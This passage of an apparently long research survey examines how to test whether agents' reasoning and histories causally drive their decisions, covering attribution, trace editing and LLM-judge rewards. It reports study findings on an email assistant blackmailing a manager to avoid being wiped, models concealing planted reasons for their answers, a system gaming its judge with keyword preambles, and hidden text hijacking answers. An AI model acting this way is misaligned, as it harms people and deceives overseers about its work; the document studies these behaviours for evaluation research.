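Another reason for caution is that the agents had learned to run their own searches, and here they couldn't. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the models' citations come from somewhat different sets of questions. Finally, no model was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the effect of the rewards can't be separated from the effect of the data.

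A moved citation is also open to interpretation. The models were instructed to answer using only the passages, and the cartoon summary does contain the words once they have been planted there. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing it could be following those instructions, and they haven't checked by hand how often this explanation applies.

A moved citation also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation number. To find out whether the answer depended on the article, one would have to remove or alter it and see whether the model still names Ledger. Wallat and colleagues list a similar test, in which the relevant information in the cited document changes, but they tested only the effect of irrelevant additions.

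### Many items in one experiment

Deleting entries one at a time takes many runs. If an agent's history has 50 entries and the experimenter wants 20 runs for each deletion, plus 20 with the full history, she needs 1,020 runs to study a single decision. Deleting each possible pair of entries would take another 24,500 runs.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed by deleting many items at once. It estimates which parts of a context led a model to write a particular statement. The method removes a random selection of sentences from the context, records how the probability of the original statement changes, and repeats this with other selections. A simple statistical model is then used to estimate how much each sentence contributed.

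Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the context and 0 if it goes, and let $f(v)$ be the probability that the language model gives its original response with the remaining sentences. ContextCite fits

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score for sentence $i$, and $b$ is a constant. The logarithm on the left turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size, which suits a sum of weights better. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a context with 98 sentences.

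ContextCite calculates the probability of the original text directly, so it also avoids the noise of counting outcomes across repeated runs. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models don't always provide.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarisation with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 selections, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similar wording or deleting one sentence at a time. They also tested it on cases with a known cause, in which text hidden in an article hijacked the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source in 85% to 99% of these cases, depending on the attack and model.

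Random selections help when two entries carry the same information. Suppose the shopping agent's record says "Set size filter to 42" and then "Results now show size 42 only". With invented numbers, the agent sorts by price with probability 0.90 if it has either entry and 0.10 if it has neither. Deleting one entry at a time finds no effect. Random selections sometimes remove both, so each entry gets a positive weight. If each of the four combinations appears equally often and LASSO doesn't shrink the weights, the fitted model predicts:

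| Entries left in the record | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Either one | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The method correctly finds that the entries matter, but it wrongly predicts that removing one of them would make a difference. A sum of separate weights can't represent "either is enough" or "both are necessary". Cohen-Wang and colleagues' predictions became less accurate when they scored single words instead of sentences, and they suspect a similar problem, that words depend on one another more strongly. Entries in an agent's record may also depend strongly on one another, since later actions often make sense only in light of earlier ones.

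With an agent, the experimenter also has to choose what to score. When ContextCite scores part of a response, it holds the preceding text fixed. Scoring only the click would therefore leave the agent's trace unchanged when entries are removed from the history, and the weights would miss any effect those entries had on the click through the trace.

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt attribution to agents differently. They reveal the history one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the log-probability of the agent's eventual action. They then score each sentence in the most important steps by how much removing it lowers that log-probability and how well the sentence supports the action by itself.

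They tried this on eight cases they had constructed with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund, which the method traces to a memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores. In another, an assistant told to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The method found that the most influential step was the user's report that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had been a good purchase. These answers are plausible, but revealing steps in order gives all the credit for repeated information to the step that comes first. In the shopping example, "Set size filter to 42" would get all the credit and the next entry none.

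A single score for each step can also be too coarse. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action can contain several decisions, each with its own basis in the history. An agent that refunds £40 to a customer's old card has decided to give a refund, how much to refund and which card to use. The paper's method therefore starts with a specific question about the action and looks for the parts of the history relevant to that question.

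### When the edit gets in the way

All these methods assume that the agent responds to the missing information and not to how odd the remaining history looks. That assumption may fail with shuffled logs and strings of symbols, which an agent would rarely see in normal use. Even a clean deletion can create an impossible history, such as one where the agent is on a checkout page with no record of adding anything to its basket.

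Researchers can measure part of this problem by making a similar edit that shouldn't matter. Khan and Bhuyan, who replaced a passage with one from a different question, first checked how often the models cited the foreign passage when nothing was planted in it. The models did so in 17 of 7,625 cases, so the replacement alone could explain very little of the effect. For the shopping agent, researchers could delete the entry about the newsletter pop-up and check that the agent's clicks stay the same.

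Even a realistic edit may leave behaviour unchanged if the model can get the same fact from another source, a problem called overdetermination. The experimenter can hide a "Size: 42" label on the screen as well as editing the record, but no edit to the input can remove a fact the model learned in training.

Some tests still cost little to run. Khan and Bhuyan scored 36,690 records using only free computing time on Kaggle, a data-science website. Their models answered in a single step from saved text. To follow an agent through the rest of a task, an experimenter needs a shop that she can reset to the same stock, prices and basket before every run.

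## Does the decision depend on the sentence that mentions the history?

Editing an agent's record can show that its decision depends on its history, but not whether the sentence mentioning that history affects the decision, because the record can also affect the decision directly. To test the sentence's effect, an experimenter has to leave the record unchanged and edit the trace.

### Two ways to remove a sentence

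Suppose the agent writes:

> I have already set the size filter. I should not open the filter panel again. I will click "Price: low to high".

After deleting the first sentence, an experimenter can either keep the other two and see what the agent clicks, or discard them too and let the agent continue writing from that point.

If she keeps the other two sentences, the agent will almost certainly click the price button, because it states in the last one that it will. The first sentence may still be the reason the agent wrote them. If she discards them, the agent can look at its record and write "The size is already 42" a line later. It then makes the same click because the fact is back in the trace.

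She could also cut the trace after the first sentence and make the agent act immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it then clicks the price button 95% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. If it can keep writing before it acts, the figures are 95% and 93%, because it nearly always restates the fact. The sentence has an effect of 55 points in the first test and 2 in the second. Both results can be right, because the agent needs the fact in its trace before it acts but can write it again after one statement of it is deleted.

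Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran both kinds of test on ten maths problems. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time, with traces that averaged 144 sentences. In one test they stopped the model before and after each sentence and made it answer at once, 100 times each. In the other they let it write 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. They compared the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

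$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ give every answer $a$ the same probability, and grows as they move apart.

Calculations looked most important when the model was forced to answer, but plans and changes of mind mattered more when it could continue reasoning. A calculation may produce the answer, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation inevitable. A plan does little to help a model that has to answer before carrying it out.

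Bogdan and colleagues also left the sentence in place and blocked the model's attention to it, so that it could not directly affect later words. This requires access to the model's internals. The resulting scores agreed only modestly with those from continuations, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking attention aims to isolate direct effects, but a sentence's importance depends a good deal on how it is measured.

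### When the thought comes back

When a sentence is removed from a reasoning trace, the model often begins its continuation by paraphrasing it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only continuations whose first new sentence differed in meaning from the removed one. This filter doesn't exclude continuations that restate the same idea later, such as ten sentences on.

In a follow-up, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept removing the thought wherever it reappeared. They call the number of removals needed to get rid of it the sentence's *resilience*. They then measured its effect using only the continuations that never returned to it:

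$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, the $T_j$ are the sentences of the new continuation, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with and without the original sentence.

They applied this to a well-known test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a manager plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four open models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain what the model did. These sentences disappeared after about one to four removals and had a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a two-way decision near 50%, that is a shift of roughly two to four percentage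 points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

The threat of being wiped may still have had an influence. The emails about it stayed in the model's context throughout, so the model could have responded to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues similarly note that their method can't detect what happens inside the model.

Keeping only the continuations in which a thought never returns also has a drawback, because those continuations may be unusual. The shopping agent might stay silent about the filter mainly when it has decided to leave the shop and look elsewhere. Its behaviour would then look very different without the sentence, but the missing sentence would be a result of the decision to leave, not its cause.

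An edit can also fail because it doesn't sound like the model. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas into the traces. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from another trace barely changed the final decision, and models often ignored or quickly overrode them. When they sampled next sentences from the model and picked one with the meaning they wanted, the effects were much larger, and some insertions eliminated blackmail altogether. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that a sentence doesn't matter.

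The influence of context can also be spread across a trace, with no single sentence carrying much of it. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion had swayed a model. For each question, they chose a trace that never mentioned the opinion and pasted longer and longer portions of it into a prompt that left the opinion out. The answer the professor supposedly favored became more likely as the portion grew, usually gradually rather than with a jump at one sentence. A similar test would work for the shopping agent. If its trace still leads it to the price button after the experimenter deletes the filter entry, the trace carries the information, even if no sentence names the filter.

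### Planting a mistake

Researchers can also insert a wrong thought instead of removing one. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) did this with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each problem. The researchers placed this argument at the beginning of a model's trace and let the model continue as though the argument were its own. They compared the result with an ordinary run and counted only cases where the planted argument contradicted the model's original reasoning.

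Their definition of faithfulness has two parts. *Stance consistency* requires the reasoning, any explanation and the answer to support the same conclusion, unless the model points out what was wrong with the earlier reasoning when it changes course. Both runs have to meet this condition. *Causal influence* requires the planted argument to change the conclusion of the model's subsequent reasoning, its answer, or both. The table applies these rules to four possible responses, assuming that the ordinary run was consistent:

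| Response to the planted mistake | Consistent? | Anything changed? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it to the wrong answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows it, then gives the original answer without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Points out the mistake and returns to the original answer | Yes | No | No |
| Returns to the original answer without comment | No | No | No |

The third response seems perfectly good. It explains what is wrong with the argument and rejects it, but the formula counts the response as unfaithful because the conclusion stayed the same.

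Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful by this definition. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73.3% of cases, compared with 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 26.1% for Magistral-Small. Inconsistency after the planted mistake was the most common reason for failure, so open corrections like the one in the third row can't account for most of the unfaithful cases. In many failures, the model abandoned the mistake without saying so, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. Models were faithful in 24.2% of coding cases and 28.1% of mathematical ones, but in 70.2% of legal ones. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a mathematical error before it can finish, whereas it can often defend a legal argument either way.

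Training also seemed to affect faithfulness. In two families of seven-billion-parameter models, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other.

Silent corrections complicate tests that corrupt a sentence about history. Suppose the experimenter replaces the shopping agent's first sentence with "I have not set a size filter yet." If the agent opens the filter panel, the sentence influenced it. If it clicks the price button anyway, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have checked the record and found the sentence false, which would be a use of its history that the trace might not show.

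### Planting an instruction and asking about it

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the trace rather than mistakes. They asked models for lists that nearly always included Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, but started the trace with a decision to leave him out. An "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a "plausible" one said that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, and another LLM judged whether the reply acknowledged the planted reason as the model's own.

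The study covered 50 questions, with 100 responses per model and condition:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected item in the list** | | | |
| Nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| **Planted reason acknowledged** | | | |
| Extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

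The planted text lowered the rate at which the expected item appeared by 56 to 93 points, so text in a trace can strongly affect the answer. But "I must avoid Einstein" is an instruction, whereas the agent has to work out what follows from a statement of fact like "I have already set the size filter", so such a statement could have much less influence.

The acknowledgement rates are harder to interpret because the paper describes the follow-up question in two ways. In one description, the question followed only responses that omitted the item, and in the other it followed all 30,000. If it followed all of them, some models had to explain why an item was missing when it was in their list. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the plausible cases, so its acknowledgement rate among real omissions could be as high as 63%. The same adjustment leaves every rate for extreme reasons below 20%.

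When the models didn't acknowledge the planted reason, they gave other reasons, such as wanting to represent different fields of science. Asking an agent which part of its trace or history it relied on therefore can't replace the editing experiment.

Similar experiments on agents that use tools are rarer. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave scientific agents partial records of earlier successful runs on the same tasks. One or two steps were enough to improve performance in routine work such as building a machine-learning model. In harder tasks, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. These records combined reasoning with tool calls and their results, so the improvement could have come from the tool results alone. Testing this would require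 giving agents the same tool calls and results without the reasoning.

### How much of a trace is necessary?

If many sentences in a trace are dispensable, a sentence about history could easily be one of them. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated how important each step is by replacing it with something incompatible and letting the model continue. A step scores high if the replacement repeatedly turns a correct final answer into a wrong one, and low if the model usually recovers.

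On ten questions, the average score was 0.41. After Chen and colleagues pruned the traces, the remaining steps averaged 0.88, and the minimum rose from 0.21 to 0.67. They take this as evidence of substantial redundancy in the traces they analysed, but caution that the sample is small.

Removing low scores raises any average, so the increase is less informative than it looks. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and dropping the last two raises it to 0.9 without changing the other two. The original 0.41 is more informative about the traces, but a step may score low either because it was useless or because the model detected the replacement and corrected for it.

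Sentences that announce a check seem especially likely to have no effect on the decision. DeepSeek-R1 often checked its work after reaching a wrong answer, but the checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning and fixed only five answers, all of which had been wrong only in their formatting. When an agent writes "Let me review what I have done so far", that sentence could also have no effect on what it decides.

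Restating earlier information looks more promising. Chen and colleagues found that steps reviewing or reorganising earlier results made up about four percentage points more of correct traces than of incorrect ones. In one failed trace, the model wrote down two conditions but later left out the second. The pattern also appeared in a newer model, MiniMax-M2, and in programming problems. However, an LLM did most of the labelling, and for the traces that people labelled, the difference could be anywhere from −6.7 to +9.4 points. Correct traces may also contain more restatement because the model was already solving the problem correctly.

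Repeated information can hide the effect of a step in a trace, just as it can with entries in the history. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this by testing each step twice, once with the preceding steps intact and once with all of them altered. Each test slightly changes the numbers in the step and checks whether the model's immediate answer changes. The paper calls steps that affect the answer "true-thinking" and those with little effect "decorative". A second statement about the filter might look decorative when the first is intact but affect the answer when the first is altered.

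### Can readers tell which sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace a later one depends on. They took traces for school maths problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, deleted one sentence, kept the others fixed and had the model rewrite the next sentence. Both models always chose the most probable next word, so any change came from the deletion. Eighty participants, most with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions. In each, they picked which of four earlier sentences would change a marked later sentence if deleted. They also saw how the later sentence would begin after the deletion.

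Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no clear difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

One question concerned a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the more obvious candidate, which is the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

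This example also shows the limits of the test. Deleting the remark changed what the model wrote next, but the problem was so easy that the final answer would probably have been the same. People might be better at spotting sentences that affect a decision. Results also differed between models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B's. Still, people did so poorly that their judgments can't serve as the reference for whether a sentence influenced what followed, though they can for mention and textual support.

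A sentence's closeness to the decision is also a poor guide to whether the decision depends on it. In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

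LLM judges face the same difficulty when they label traces. Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to map how the steps in their scientific agents' traces depended on one another. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, meaning that an agent obtained a result but did not take it up in its later reasoning. An agent could still have chosen its next experiment because of that result without saying so.

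*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares LLM judges' ratings of a step's importance with its measured importance. The judge receives a question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimates how often the model would reach the same final answer if it continued from that step. The difference between the estimates for consecutive steps is the judged importance of the later one. In another version, the judge estimates this difference directly, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because importance is defined this way, sampling continuations can show how far off the judge is.

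The measurement is also noisy. With 100 continuations before the sentence and 100 after it, and an answer that appears about half the time, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a five-point shift in the decision would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reliably detecting a shift that small would take well over a thousand continuations on each side for one sentence in one trace.

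## What does a model learn when the judge's verdict is its reward?

A judge that credits empty mentions during an evaluation gives the developer a misleading score. When the same verdicts serve as rewards, training also changes the agent to get more favorable verdicts. The size of that change depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, and a small bonus can have far more influence than its weight suggests.

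### How the algorithm scales a bonus

Wang and colleagues trained their screen agent with GRPO, in which a model writes several responses to the same prompt and the algorithm compares them. It converts each response's reward into an *advantage*, which Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, write as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, the mean and standard deviation are over the whole group of responses, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude. The calculations below ignore $\delta$.

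For actions without screen coordinates, the HAR reward is 1 for a right action, plus $\gamma = 0.2$ if the judge finds a mention of the history. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at one step, one for each combination of right or wrong action and mention or no mention. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.51.

| Action | Judge's verdict | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if $\gamma = 0.02$ |
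|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1.2 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Right | No | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.2 | −0.78 | −0.98 |
| Wrong | No | 0 | −1.18 | −1.02 |

These advantages are sensible because right actions get higher advantages than wrong ones whatever the judge answers. A mention adds about 0.39, but only 0.04 with the smaller $\gamma$.

Now suppose all four actions are right and two of the traces mention the history. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The advantages are +1 for the traces that mention the history and −1 for the others, so the verdict alone determines which responses the agent learns to repeat.

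A smaller bonus doesn't help. With $\gamma = 0.02$, the rewards are 1.02, 1.02, 1.00 and 1.00, the standard deviation falls to 0.01, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. More generally, if the actions are equally good and a share $p$ of the traces passes, the standard deviation is $\gamma\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and $\gamma$ cancels:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

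These values would shrink only if $\gamma$ were small enough to be comparable with $\delta$. The formula also applies when all the actions are wrong and get no reward. Clicks are less likely to tie exactly, because the HAR reward also gives points for accuracy, and differences in accuracy add to the spread.

As the agent improves, groups in which all four actions are right should become more common. Without a judge, those actions earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the step. Adding the judge makes the step train the agent, but only to pass the judge. For example, if the "Size: 42" label is on the screen, the agent learns to write "I have already set the size filter" more often, although it chooses the right button with or without that sentence.

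### When nearly every trace passes

The judge stops influencing training once every trace passes. If an agent takes two right and two wrong actions and mentions its history each time, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the judge's 0.2 bonus, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. So the judge gives no further guidance to an agent that always mentions its history, even when it doesn't matter.

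Shortly before that point, a single verdict can have a large effect. If all eight actions in a group are right and seven traces pass, the eighth trace gets an advantage of −2.65, while the others get +0.38 each. As real failures become rare, mistakes are likely to make up a larger share of the judge's "no" verdicts, and the algorithm penalises a trace as heavily for a mistaken "no" as for a correct one.

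Han and colleagues ran into a nearly saturated judge while developing a system called TraceLift. It trains one model, the planner, to write reasoning for another, the executor, whose weights stay fixed. The executor reads the problem and the reasoning, then writes a program or an answer for a checker to test. To find out whether the reasoning helped, the researchers also run the executor without it. The *uplift*, $u$, is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, usually estimated from three runs of each. The planner's reward is

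$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.5\,m\,u,$$

where $R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the executor's output passes the check and 0 if it fails. The quality score $m$, between 0 and 1, comes from a judge that reads only the problem and the reasoning.

Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three runs by itself and in all three with the planner's reasoning. The uplift is 2/3, so reasoning with a quality score of 0.9 gets a reward of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2/3 = 0.8$. If the executor already solves the problem every time, the uplift is zero and the reward is 0.5, whatever the quality score. When the reasoning makes the executor succeed less often, a higher quality score lowers the reward further.

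The researchers trained the finished system's judge model on 6,000 problems, each with good reasoning and several versions that contain planted errors. For comparison, they prompted an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2024, with the same marking scheme. It gave the maximum score of 1.0 to 573 of 600 traces.

They also prove what would happen if a judge gave every trace in a group the same score, $c$. Let $q$ be the executor's chance of success with a particular trace and $q_0$ its chance without one. The expected reward is

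$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,c\,(q - q_0) = 0.5(1+c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0.$$

The last term is the same for every trace in the group, so subtracting the mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $0.5(1+c)$. The planner is then rewarded only for how each trace's $q$ compares with the others in the group, as it would be if the reward were for correct outputs alone.

The table shows how often the executor solved coding problems after the researchers had trained a Qwen2.5-7B planner with different rewards:

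| Reward for the planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49% |
| Correct output only | 52.28% |
| Correct output, plus the trained judge's score | 51.55% |
| Correct output, plus the prompted judge's score × uplift | 51.54% |
| Trained judge's score × uplift only | 52.69% |
| Correct output, plus the trained judge's score × uplift (TraceLift) | 54.89% |

The planner did slightly worse with the prompted judge than with a reward for correct outputs alone. The difference was nine of 1,228 test results, which could easily be chance, and the lemma predicts roughly equal performance.

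The version that adds the trained judge's score without the uplift is closest in form to the HAR reward, since a high score raises the reward whether or not the reasoning helps. It did no better than rewarding correct outputs alone.

One of the paper's examples shows that reasoning can look good but be of little use. For a problem about Fibonacci numbers, a planner can give the standard recursive definition, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. This is correct, and a judge could well approve of it, but a program that follows it literally repeats so much work that it may run out of time. The planner trained with TraceLift instead told the executor to keep the last two values and update them in a loop.

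TraceLift's 2.6-point lead is somewhat uncertain. When the researchers estimated the uplift from five runs instead of three, the score fell to 53.18%, although the estimates should have been more accurate. They suggest that averaging more runs weakened the contrast between traces. Alternatively, scores may vary by a point or two between training runs, in which case some differences in the table are noise. More reassuringly, TraceLift's average was 0.8 to 4.5 points higher than that of training on correct outputs alone, in both coding and mathematics, for all three model families tested.

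### A higher pass rate without better work

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that learned its judge's vocabulary. The system's agents, which run on proprietary models released in 2026, check contract clauses against policy. For each clause, an agent decides whether it violates the policy, quotes the relevant text and explains its decision. An LLM judge compares the explanation with a human reviewer's.

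This system improves its agents without changing any model's weights. One LLM diagnoses failed cases, another rewrites the agent's instructions, and the system keeps a rewrite only if the measured pass rate does not fall. In one case, the rewriting LLM found that the judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, and it added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

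Wahi gives no figure for that precision, and each set of cases with graded explanations has fewer than 20. Still, chance probably doesn't explain such a large jump, since repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by one case at most.

The original 23.1% pass rate may have been too low. In another example, the judge failed an agent that had found the right clause and given a valid reason, because an expected phrase was missing. Some explanations that passed after the rewrite may have deserved to pass before it. But the new instructions added terms that helped explanations pass to good and bad explanations alike, so the higher pass rate didn't show that the reasoning had improved.

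It is uncertain how far this carries over to GRPO. The LLM that rewrote the instructions worked from a written diagnosis of the failures, which could have helped it find the judge's preferences. With GRPO, the model gets only numerical rewards, and it has to write a rewarded phrase by chance before training can reinforce it. But it could easily write a phrase like "Based on the history" in some of its early attempts.

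Wrong verdicts can also train away good behaviour. In another of Wahi's cases, a software error had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong, and the system then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A history-use judge could do similar damage by answering "no" when an agent uses its history without mentioning it. If all the actions in a group were right and some other traces passed the judge, GRPO would make that agent's reasoning less likely, even if it made the best use of the history.

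### Where a judge's rewards improved the reasoning

LLM judges' verdicts have also improved models, and the best example here comes from law. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to turn 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of the issues each court decided. In one insurance dispute, for example, the company has to pay only if a death was an accident, and a death counts as an accident only if it was sudden, fortuitous and external.

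A model reads the facts of a case, reasons about them and predicts the court's order. A judge then checks its reasoning against the tree. If there are $N$ issues below the main claim, the model's score out of 10 is

$$5\,\mathbb{I}[\text{order correct}] + \frac{2}{N}\,n_{\text{raised}} + \frac{3}{N}\,n_{\text{correct}},$$

where $n_{\text{raised}}$ counts the issues that the model raised and $n_{\text{correct}}$ those it also decided as the court did.

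The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from 2025, with GRPO on this score. The judge during training was the larger Gemma-3-27B. On the test cases, the small model's average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to Gemma-3-27B's 4.82. A reward for the final order alone raised the small model's average only to 4.31.

Gemini-2.0-Flash, a different model from the judge used to train the small model, graded the test, so the small model's gains can't come only from quirks of the training judge. The two judges may still share some weaknesses. Gemini-2.0-Flash tended to give models credit for issues that lawyers thought the models had missed or decided wrongly.

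The final orders are more convincing evidence, because a model can't get the order right just by writing persuasively. The model trained on the full score predicted the order more accurately than the one trained on the order alone. A plausible reason is that when every response in a GRPO group gets the order wrong, a reward for the order can't separate them, but the scores for individual issues still can. Lee and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

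Training led the model to raise fewer issues, even though it earned $2/N$ for raising an issue even if it then decided that issue wrongly. The researchers suggest that the model learned to avoid uncertain issues because a mistake on one often spoils the conclusions that depend on it.

Rewarding mentions therefore doesn't always lead to more of them. In these cases, the model could lose the five points for the court's order if it handles an issue badly. The shopping agent risks much less by noting that it has already set the size filter.

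The legal judge also had an easier task than a history-use judge. It could compare the reasoning with the court's own issues and conclusions, and two groups of lawyers who did the same task agreed closely. A history-use judge with only a trace and a record has no reference list of the past actions that affected the decision.

Some extra rewards may be useful for only part of training. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese legal tasks with rewards for its results and six extra rewards for qualities such as layout, style and genuine citations. Keeping all six throughout gave an average score of 0.767, about the same as using none (0.768). The score rose to 0.779 when the researchers used the six extra rewards one at a time, dropped each once progress on a separate set of cases stalled, and then returned to the best version of the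 model so far. Without that last step the score was 0.772, so returning to the best version accounts for part of the small gain. A developer could similarly drop a memory bonus once nearly every trace passes.

### Rewards that compare answers with and without context

A reward can also depend on what happens when the model lacks some of its context. *PrLM* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this for personalised writing, such as writing a title for a research abstract in the style of a particular author, whose earlier abstracts and titles serve as a profile. The researchers trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with GRPO. The reward combines similarity to the text the user wrote, a check that the response includes reasoning, and a score for personalisation.

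To create the personalisation score, they had an LLM answer each of 5,000 requests twice, once with the user's profile and once without it. They then trained a reward model to prefer the answer written with the profile, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s_p - s_n).$$

Here $s_p$ is the score of the answer written with the profile, $s_n$ is the score of the other answer, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The loss is low when the reward model scores the personalised answer well above the other.

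Each pair of answers comes from a real intervention in which only the presence of the profile was meant to differ. But the reward model receives only the request and one answer, without the profile or the answering model's reasoning. It therefore gives a title for a given abstract the same score whether the author prefers short titles or long ones. The reward model can learn what answers written with a profile tend to look like, but it can't determine whether an answer suits a particular user or whether the profile influenced it.

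Adding the personalisation score did improve the results. On the research titles, it raised word overlap with the author's real title from 35.07 to 36.74, and the gains on news headlines and rephrased tweets were between one and two points. These gains do not show that the model relied more on its profile. The published scores allow a rough check, because Zhang and colleagues also tested the fully trained model without any profile:

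| Task | Original model, no profile | Original model, with profile | Difference | Trained model, no profile | Trained model, with profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.29 | 9.66 | 8.37 | 3.21 | 12.02 | 8.81 |
| Research titles | 25.19 | 30.21 | 5.02 | 34.36 | 36.74 | 2.38 |
| Tweets | 26.83 | 32.46 | 5.63 | 34.45 | 35.96 | 1.51 |

On two of the three tasks, the profile made less difference after training than before. There, much of what the model learned seems to be how to write better titles and tweets for anyone. The profile could still have changed the wording in ways this measure misses, and a model that does well without a profile has less room to benefit from one. Either way, the higher scores are weak evidence of greater causal use of the profile.

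The designs differ mainly in what they remove when they calculate a reward:

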